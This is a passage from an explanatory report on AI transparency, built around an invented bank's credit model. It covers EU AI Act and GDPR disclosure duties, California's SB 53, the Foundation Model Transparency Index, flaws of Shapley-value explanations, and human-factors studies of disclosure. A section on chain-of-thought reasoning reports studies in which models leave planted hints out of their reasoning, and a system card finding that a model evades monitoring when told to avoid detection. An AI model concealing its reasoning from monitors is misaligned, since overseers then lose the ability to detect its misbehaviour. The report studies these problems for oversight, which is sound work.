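Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to make them "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Where relevant, the instructions must include the system's performance for particular groups and information that helps to explain its output. This information goes to the deployer, so the article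 resembles the human-factors view more than the accountability view.

Busuioc and colleagues concluded that, under the 2021 draft, a provider could comply with this article without revealing much about how its system worked, by telling deployers how to use the system and providing statistics about its output. The adopted text keeps the phrase "sufficiently transparent" and still does not require an interpretable model or publication of the code. Regulators can demand more. Busuioc and colleagues note that the draft allowed regulators to obtain training data and, on a reasoned request, source code, but confidentiality rules limited what regulators could pass on to journalists or campaigners.

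Some other criticisms in *Reclaiming transparency* no longer hold. The draft Act gave affected people no right to information about a system and no way to complain to the regulators who enforce the Act. Article 85 of the adopted Act allows complaints, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

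Article 50 covers situations in which people might not realise they are dealing with AI. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate sound, pictures, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Deployers must tell people when they use systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features. People must receive all this information by their first interaction with the system or first exposure to its output.

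Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The developer must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give companies that build products with the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of open-source models must still publish the summary, but they do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies unless the model poses a systemic risk as defined in the Act.

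### Which of these duties apply in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts or toys, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

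The Omnibus exempts high-risk systems from Article 13 if they are already on the market or in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank installs a credit model in March 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the provider may never have to supply the instructions. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

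Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the law firm COBALT reports that the European Commission has published guidelines on it. Under the Omnibus, providers whose generative systems were on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output. Article 53 has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, while developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained full investigation and enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

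Whether applicants can rely on Article 86 yet is less clear. The Omnibus did not change its start date, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a credit model as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant who relied on it before then would probably face a dispute over whether any system yet counts as high-risk, so the GDPR is the safer basis for a request in December 2026.

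### California's law on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers a narrower group of companies and a different subject. It applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

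These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Any developer covered by the law must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments in this report and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

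Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

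In Busuioc and colleagues' terms, this is mostly communication. The developer writes the framework and the report, and may remove trade secrets or sensitive security details before publishing them. But the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, requires developers to keep the unredacted versions for five years, and protects certain employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These provisions give outsiders some chance of discovering a false account and acting on it, although the law does not require an independent audit.

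### What each duty discloses

The table sorts the duties by the three disclosures from human factors. Some of the information falls outside all three.

| Duty | Who tells whom | When | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | The organisation responsible for the data tells the affected person | When it obtains the data, and again on request | Inner workings, with the consequences for the person |
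| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system tells the deployer | With the system, from December 2027 for credit assessment | Goals and performance, with enough about the inner workings to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 50 | The provider or deployer tells the person who meets the system or its output | By the first interaction or exposure | None of the three, since it reveals only that AI is involved |
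| AI Act, Article 53, technical documentation | The model's developer tells the AI Office or national authorities | On request | Goals, inner workings and performance |
| AI Act, Article 53, information for builders | The model's developer tells companies that use the model in their products | When they plan to use it, with updates | Goals and performance, with some inner workings |
| AI Act, Article 53, training summary | The model's developer tells the public | When the model goes on the market | None of the three, since it describes where the training data came from |
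| SB 53, published documents | The frontier developer tells the public | At release for the report, and yearly review for the framework | Goals and some performance, with the company's safety procedures |
| SB 53, incident reports | The frontier developer tells the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Performance, in the form of failures |

Researchers designed the three categories for operators, who already know they are working with a machine and seldom need to know where its training data came from. Outsiders may need to know both. A writer cannot object to a company's use of her books unless she knows about it, and the company's safety procedures matter to people who will never use its model. A complete account of a system's goals, inner workings and performance would therefore leave out some of what an organisation owes the public.

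### What the bank would owe

In the bank's case, one of these duties could easily be met while another is neglected. Suppose that in 2028 the bank uses a neural network that it bought from a software company after the high-risk duties began. The company meets its duty under Article 13 with excellent instructions, which include the network's purpose and its accuracy for different kinds of borrower, but the refused applicant learns nothing from them. If the bank decides automatically and answers a request for information with only the words "insufficient creditworthiness", it breaches the GDPR.

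Conversely, the bank might send every refused applicant a clear letter describing the data it used and the changes that would have led to approval. This could satisfy the GDPR even if the software company had never told the bank how accurate the network was for self-employed people. The company would then breach Article 13 of the AI Act, and the bank's officers would not know when to distrust the refusals they were explaining.

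If the bank had built the network itself, it would be both provider and deployer, and the instructions required by Article 13 would pass only between its own departments. The provider of a high-risk system must normally register it, along with its instructions, in a public EU database, where a determined applicant might find them. Busuioc and colleagues warn that these entries contain only what the provider chooses to include. They also expected the database to miss many uses of AI, because the draft Act required providers to register but not the organisations that used their systems.

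If the bank's website had a chatbot, other duties would apply. The chatbot's provider could comply with Article 50 by telling applicants in one sentence that they are talking to an AI system. Under Article 53, the developer of the underlying language model would owe documents to the AI Office and to the chatbot's builder. These disclosures would not explain to the applicant how the credit model works. Article 50 would not normally cover the credit model, because it neither converses with applicants nor generates synthetic media.

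The loan officer's role also affects the applicant's rights. The GDPR provisions that CK relied on concern decisions based solely on automated processing. If an officer seriously reviews each case and often departs from the model's output, the bank can argue that these provisions do not apply. The Court of Justice limited this argument in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The argument would therefore be unlikely to succeed if the officer confirmed every refusal. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR provisions do not, because it does not require full automation.

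The original lending formula might fall outside the AI Act. Busuioc and colleagues note that the draft's definition of AI included linear regression. The adopted definition depends on whether a system infers how to produce its output, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that some traditional regression methods fall outside it. The bank could then have fewer duties under the Act because it used a model that is easier to follow. The GDPR would still apply, whatever type of model the bank used.

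The applicant is least likely to learn how well the model performs. The bank could honestly explain its procedure to an applicant with a predicted default probability of 0.50 without mentioning that only 300 of the 1,000 past borrowers with similar scores defaulted. The applicant would understand the refusal and could correct any wrong data, but would not know the best ground for contesting the decision, which is that the model overestimates the risk for people with similar scores. The instructions under Article 13 would state the system's accuracy in the provider's tests, but those tests might not include the bank's own borrowers.

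### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Laws set minimum disclosure duties, and researchers have tried to measure how much companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. Each indicator covers a particular kind of information about the company's main model or its own practices, and a company received one point for each kind it had disclosed.

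The indicators fall into three groups. The first 34 cover the resources that go into a model, including the sources of its training data, the pay and location of the people who produced data for it, and the energy and water used in training. Another 30 cover the model and its release, including its architecture, its risks and whether outsiders could reproduce the company's tests. The last 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, how the company enforces its rules and whether it protects whistleblowers.

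The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, and disclosed six things that no other company did. Wan and colleagues put it in a top group with Writer and AI21 Labs, and the three averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15, with Midjourney and xAI lowest at 14 each.

Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and what effects that use has. Most companies published results from tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. This makes the results harder to trust, because a model trained on the test questions will look more capable than it is.

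The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the sharp fall in the latest figure may come from changes in the measurement. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and, according to the project page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, made several of them more demanding. It also scored new companies. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

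Effort also affects the scores. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports, and the index team compiled reports for the other six. Wan and colleagues found that the companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A low score may therefore mean that a company refuses to disclose information, or that it has not made the effort to gather it in one place.

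A high score does not mean that anyone can follow the model. IBM received its 95 for Granite 3.3, a family of language models with billions of weights, too many for anyone to work through by hand. Only a few indicators concern the model's mechanism, such as those on its architecture, its code and whether its weights are open. Even on these, a company earns points for making the material available, whether or not anyone can understand it. A company can score well by disclosing its water use, organisation chart and policy on deleting data, which outsiders may have good reasons to want.

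A high score also does not mean that a model is safe or accurate. A company earns the point for publishing a risk evaluation whether the risks are large or small. If the bank published only its lending formula, it would earn very few points on such an index, even though anyone with a calculator could reproduce its decisions.

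## Whether an explanation made after the fact counts as transparency

Suppose the bank uses a neural network and runs a separate program to explain each refusal. Researchers disagree about whether these explanations make the network transparent. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues think they do not. They treat transparency as a passive characteristic, which a model has if people can understand it as it stands. They treat explainability as an active one, because it depends on somebody taking steps to clarify the model. On their account, the network needs post hoc explanations because it is not transparent. Skraaning and colleagues argue that simple models and post hoc explanations both disclose information about automation, so both serve seeing-into transparency.

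Part of this disagreement is verbal, because one group is describing models and the other is describing what people receive. But the second position also depends on whether each explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output. An explanation that isn't faithful doesn't disclose the system's inner workings. If the program gives a missed payment as the reason when that payment had no effect on the network's output, the applicant has learned nothing about how the network works, however clear the letter is. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept a similar condition, describing an explanation as both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people.

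### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

Many post hoc methods score each input by its importance. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced one of the best known, SHAP, which scores the inputs for a single prediction. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the inputs, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline.

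Take a new invented lender, a black box that the bank can run but not read. It considers only whether an applicant has high debt and whether they have missed a payment, and it gives these risks of default:

- 0.10 with neither factor
- 0.20 with high debt alone
- 0.20 with a missed payment alone
- 0.50 with both

An applicant with both factors has a risk of 0.50, so the bank refuses the loan. To divide the 0.40 above the baseline, start with neither factor and add them one at a time. Adding high debt raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.20, and then adding the missed payment raises it from 0.20 to 0.50. In this order, debt gets 0.10 and the missed payment gets 0.30. In the opposite order, the missed payment gets 0.10 and debt gets 0.30. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

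(0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20 for each factor

The two values add up to 0.40, as they should. With ten inputs there are more than 3.6 million orders, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample.

An applicant who read "missed payment: 0.20" would probably subtract it from 0.50 and expect a risk of 0.30 without the missed payment, but the lender would give 0.20. The attribution is correct by its own definition, which gives each factor half of the extra risk that comes from having both. Removing either factor removes all of that extra risk, so the risk falls by more than the factor's score.

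The mistake is harmless here, because 0.30 and 0.20 are both below the bank's limit of 0.35. But other lenders would produce exactly the same scores. If s is the risk with either factor alone, each factor's score is:

½ × [(s − 0.10) + (0.50 − s)] = 0.20

The term s cancels out, although s is what the applicant wants to know. The table shows four lenders that all give 0.10 with neither factor and 0.50 with both.

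| Risk with one factor alone | Score for the missed payment | Risk without the missed payment | Decision without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Approve |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Approve |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Refuse |

In the last row, removing the missed payment raises the risk, even though the missed payment's score suggests that it counted against the applicant. This would be strange behavior for a lender, but a reader could not detect it from the scores.

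The scores also depend on the baseline. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with a typical customer who has high debt but no missed payment. The original lender gives that customer a risk of 0.20. The applicant has the same debt, so debt gets a score of zero and the missed payment gets the whole difference of 0.30. A reader could conclude that debt doesn't matter, even though clearing it would reduce the applicant's risk from 0.50 to 0.20. Both sets of scores are correct, but readers need to know the baseline to interpret them properly.

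In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue that fixing the mathematical problems with these explanations adds further complexity, including a need for causal reasoning. For example, a bank might have to decide whether an applicant with less debt would also have been less likely to miss a payment. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that Shapley values are a natural answer to what people want from an explanation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one, or give a relevant input no importance. The proof does not show how common these cases are.

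### Rudin's objection and the case for partial accounts

Rudin objects more generally to any explanation that tries to reproduce a black box. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, the bank could use the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation worth having alongside a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. The original lending formula is an exception because it can be explained exactly. One missed payment adds exactly 0.8 to the score z, compared with having none, and the Shapley value would also be 0.8. But that number is already in the formula, so the explanation adds nothing.

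Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. If a bank used it for 10,000 applicants, 1,000 would receive an explanation that implies a different decision from the one the black box made. The bank could partly solve this by running both the black box and the explanation model, and withholding the explanation whenever they disagree. But Rudin also points out that even an explanation that predicts the black box's output almost perfectly can use completely different inputs.

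Rudin gives the example of predicting rearrest. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so an explanation based on race could closely match the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history. A defendant given that explanation would read that the model predicted an arrest because of race, although the model did not use race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS when it fitted a linear model that included race and then concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She proposes calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

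Accurate explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin discusses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that an image classifier relied on. In her example, a picture's map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "transverse flute", so the maps don't explain why the picture should be labelled a dog rather than a musical instrument.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that claim to cover everything the model does. The statement "Without the missed payment, your risk would have been 0.20" is completely true of the black-box lender, although it describes only one change for one applicant. It may be enough for an applicant who is disputing the missed payment.

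Skraaning and colleagues defend partial accounts on practical grounds. They expect that the most capable automation in future nuclear plants may be too complex for operators to understand fully, and worry that the industry could fall behind if it rejected all such automation. They therefore add a "translucent box", which gives useful but limited insight into how the automation works, to the usual glass and black boxes. It would let operators develop a simplified rationale for what the automation does. Like Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, they put models that are interpretable by design in a separate category, the glass box, so the two groups disagree less than it first seems.

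The proposal's weakness is that it aims to help operators justify and trust the automation's decisions, which a false rationale could do as well as a true one. Lee and See's goal of appropriate trust requires the limited view to be accurate, and Skraaning and colleagues had found no existing design framework for a translucent box that might show how to ensure this.

### Testing importance scores against the model

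Researchers can check importance scores by changing a model's inputs and seeing whether its output changes as the scores suggest. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used this check on two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and on three simpler ones.

They began with a mathematical result about methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline:

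sum of the scores = prediction for this case − average prediction for the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the inputs do not interact, each input gets the same score as it would by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both linear, and people often cite this as a reason to trust them.

Suppose an auditor uses the scores to judge whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's risk. The auditor has one chance of being right if it would raise the risk and another if it would lower it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, these two chances add up to no more than 1, however the auditor interprets the scores. Tossing a coin would do equally well, with a chance of 0.5 in each case.

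The proof resembles the table of four lenders. For any score, one can build a model whose output rises near the applicant and another whose output falls, then adjust how both behave for very different applicants until their scores are identical. This requires a flexible type of model, such as an ordinary neural network. The result does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

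A worst case might almost never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 test cases. For each input they examined, they made 20 copies of the case, varying only that input by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They ran the copies through the network to see how its output changed. They then checked whether the scores correctly indicated if the output was higher on average when the input increased, and if the network was unusually sensitive to that input.

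In almost all of Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods, which use only the model's behaviour near the case in question, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, no method was clearly better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues note that you can't know in advance which method will work without knowing a lot about the data and the model.

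These results are strong evidence against using SHAP to tell applicants what to change, but not against every use of its scores. The experiments tested small changes to one input at a time, not whether the scores divide a prediction fairly among the inputs, which is what Shapley values are for. The scores can mislead when people use them to answer other questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival in the trial as a whole, though a value near zero does not guarantee this.

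Their alternative is to decide exactly what the user needs to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. For the black-box lender, a single extra run without the missed payment gives the correct answer of 0.20. Harder questions need more runs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a fairly smooth model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten inputs, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially when the inputs can change together. But the bank could easily provide the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case, which tells people how a change in their data would have altered the result.

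### Written reasoning in language models

If the bank uses a language model to assess applications, the model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a decision. This text is not strictly a post hoc explanation, because it comes before the decision and the model uses it to produce the decision. Changing the text can therefore change the decision, which is not true of an explanation that a separate program writes afterwards. But the text is not a record of the network's calculations, and it may leave out something that affected the decision.

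Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied considerably from task to task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could reach the correct answer even after researchers had damaged the reasoning. In those cases, the answer did not depend on the visible steps.

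In another kind of test, researchers plant a known influence. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. When Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases for its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. According to Young, reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of full disclosure.

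Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included one. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this share better than its size did.

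How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged only 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency, and 53.9% of hints in which the user suggested an answer. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness score would not show these differences.

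Young searched for key words and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, if the bank showed a loan officer only the final answer, the officer would usually miss the influence.

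The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that some of them agreed with each other little better than chance about hints in which the user suggested an answer. These figures alone are therefore not enough to conclude that models had become more faithful since Anthropic's test, though the finding that models often leave out a hint is more secure.

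Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between a model's answers to ordinary questions. In the bank's case, a model might answer yes when asked whether applicant A is riskier than applicant B, and yes again when asked whether B is riskier than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and both answers may come from something the model has not mentioned. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

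*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also reports an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. This limits what a good result can prove. Reasoning that omits a hint that changed the answer is missing a cause, but if it mentions the hint, researchers know only that it includes that cause, and the rest could still be inaccurate.

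### Using incomplete reasoning to monitor a model

A model's written reasoning may be useful to a supervisor even if it is incomplete. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that monitoring this reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, but recommend using it alongside other safety methods. They also warn that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

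Monitorability is the degree to which people can identify particular things about a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. It is a more modest goal than faithfulness. A supervisor at a bank who wants to know whether a model uses applicants' postcodes does not need an accurate description of every step, but postcodes do have to appear in the model's reasoning when they affect its decision.

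Recent evidence suggests that models can become harder to monitor as they improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that Astra's reasoning discloses as much as an older model's did. The result does not show that Astra usually hides its reasons, because it is based largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, and because OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in the thezvi blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a further decline in monitorability in some tests.

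### Reading the network's internal representations

OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. One possibility is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study the numbers a network computes between its input and output. If this works, it discloses the model's inner workings in the most literal sense, because researchers start from the calculation rather than the model's description of it.

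In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues studied how well OpenAI's models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training were also better at reasoning without a written chain of thought, and some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Training with rewards and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. If a model can work out an answer without writing the steps, the steps may exist only in its internal activations.

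A probe is a small model trained to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. Suppose a bank trains one on its credit-risk network to detect whether an applicant has missed a payment, and the probe is right 95% of the time. This shows that the information is present inside the network, but not that the network uses it. To find out, researchers could alter the internal numbers to represent an applicant with no missed payments, while leaving the application unchanged. If the predicted risk then fell from 0.50 to 0.20, that would be good evidence that the network used the information in its decision.

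Young mentions research that used probes to look inside a model for information missing from its written reasoning about whether an answer was correct. Such work could reveal omissions that reading the text would not, and it partly answers Parcalabescu and Frank because it measures something inside the model. But a probe is itself a separate method applied after training. Its results can be wrong, and researchers have to test them just as they test importance scores.

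A probe also reveals only what its designers looked for. The bank's probe for missed payments would not show whether the network relied on postcodes. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would still call the network opaque, because nobody could follow it as a whole. Under the human-factors definition, a tested finding about one part of the network would count as disclosing some of its inner workings, although a loan officer would need someone to explain it.

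### Faithfulness for a stated use

Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define the task first applies to written reasoning and probes as well as to importance scores. An explanation can be faithful enough for one use and not for another, so a test has to begin with what the reader will do with it. For the bank, the tests might look like this:

| Who uses the explanation | What it has to get right | How the bank could test it |
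|---|---|---|
| An applicant deciding what to change | Whether the suggested change would lead to approval | Resubmit past applications with the suggested change |
| A loan officer who finds a wrong entry | How much the entry affected this decision | Correct the entry and run the model again |
| An auditor looking for the use of postcodes | Whether postcodes affect the output | Change the postcode in many applications and compare the results with the explanations |
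| A supervisor monitoring a language model | Whether its reasoning mentions what influenced it | Plant a known influence and count how often the reasoning mentions it |

The same rate of disclosure can be good enough for the supervisor but not for the applicant. Suppose a sentence in the instructions wrongly influences the bank's language model, and the model's reasoning mentions that sentence in 40% of affected cases, roughly the overall rate of the worst model in Young's test. An affected applicant sees only one case, and has a 60% chance of getting an explanation that omits the real cause. If the supervisor reads ten affected cases and the omissions are independent, the chance that none of the explanations mentions the sentence is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so the supervisor would almost certainly discover the problem.

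The omissions might not be independent, however. Young found that models acknowledged some kinds of hint much less often than others, so the reasoning might leave out this sentence nearly every time. The bank would have to test the kinds of influence it was worried about, and repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

Tests like these could settle the factual part of the disagreement. If the bank resubmitted 1,000 refused applications with the changes its letters suggested, and the network approved 990 of them, the letters would disclose something true and useful about how the network makes decisions. If it approved only 500, the letters would be unreliable explanations of its decisions, even if every applicant had found them clear. Neither result would make the network transparent in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' sense, because a person still could not follow it without the letters.

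## Whether disclosure helps the people who receive it

The bank's explanations could pass every test of faithfulness without improving any decisions. A loan officer might ignore an accurate explanation, misread it, or agree with the model just because its output came with an explanation. Researchers test whether disclosure helps by giving people the same system with more or less information about it and comparing how well they do.

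The experiments measure how well people understand a system, whether they accept its good advice and reject its bad advice, and how well the person and the system perform together. These outcomes don't always improve together. Researchers often also ask people how much they trust a system, but trust ratings are a poor guide to reliance. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports a ship-steering simulation in which people's trust in an automated adviser had a correlation of 0.45 with how often they followed it. Differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in behaviour. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found no significant correlation between trust and reliance across individuals.

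### Understanding what a robot is doing

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment that compared the robotic mule's four displays, each of which added to the one before. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of the mule. They each used all four displays, in an order that varied from person to person, and answered questions about what the mule was doing, why, and what would happen to it next.

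The display that added the mule's predictions, such as its arrival time and the resources it would use, helped most. People understood the mule's reasoning better with this display than when they saw only its current state and main motivator. They also predicted its future state better than with either of the simpler displays. They knew its current state about equally well with all four. Adding shading to show uncertainty did not help further, and workload did not differ between the displays.

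Chen and colleagues report effect sizes (η², or eta squared) of 0.061 and 0.066 for awareness, and 0.097 for trust, which also rose when the display included predictions. This means that differences between displays accounted for roughly 6% to 10% of the variation in people's scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 a large one. Skraaning and colleagues give the awareness effects as 0.6 to 0.7 but call them small, so they probably misplaced the decimal point.

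The motivator was supposed to explain the mule's reasoning, but Chen and colleagues report that the motivator alone did not improve understanding. Perhaps people found it easier to infer the reasoning from a predicted result. Someone who sees that the mule expects to lose time on its current route can guess why it is about to change routes.

The rise in trust is harder to interpret. None of the displays showed how accurate the mule's earlier predictions had been, so a mule that was always late would have looked just as informative. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) also point out, in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, that people in the mule experiments only monitored the robot and never had to intervene. The experiment is reasonable evidence that disclosure can improve understanding, but it could not test whether people relied on the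 mule appropriately.

### Deciding whether to follow advice

Experiments in which people accept or reject advice are closer to the loan officer's job. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked people to send unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, a simulated agent recommended one plan and offered another as second best. Its recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. Anyone who always accepted the recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time.

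Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed the basic plan, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest added its projections, including how uncertain they were. People were best at both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones with the fullest display. They took no longer to decide and did not report a higher workload. Reasoning and projections are especially useful in this task because they let a person see what the agent failed to take into account.

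Mercado and colleagues added projections and uncertainty together, so it is unclear from their results which of the two helped. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment but added uncertainty separately. According to Chen and colleagues, people again did best with the fullest display, though this time they took longer to decide. Showing uncertainty thus helped people choose between plans, although it had made no difference to those watching the mule. The task may explain this, because people can use uncertainty to choose the safer of two plans but have no use for it when they are only watching.

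### When more reasoning made people less careful

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues varied only the reasons an agent gave for its advice. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, and an agent named RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as "1 hour".

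When people had information about their current route but not the alternative, seeing only the reason made them less complacent. They chose better routes and didn't report a higher workload. When the age of the information was added, people did about as badly as those who had seen no reason, probably because "1 hour" is ambiguous. It could mean that the report was an hour old and possibly out of date, or that the fog was an hour away.

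A bank could make the same mistake. If the loan officer's screen displayed "missed payment, 14 months", that could mean 14 months since the missed payment or since anyone last updated the record. The bank would be disclosing more about the model's inputs, but an officer who couldn't interpret the extra detail might give up and accept the recommendation.

In this experiment, Chen and colleagues report that people who saw only the reason performed better than people who saw no reason and people who also saw how old the reason was, but trusted RoboLeader less than either group did. Choosing the display with the highest trust rating would therefore have ruled out the one that led to the best performance.

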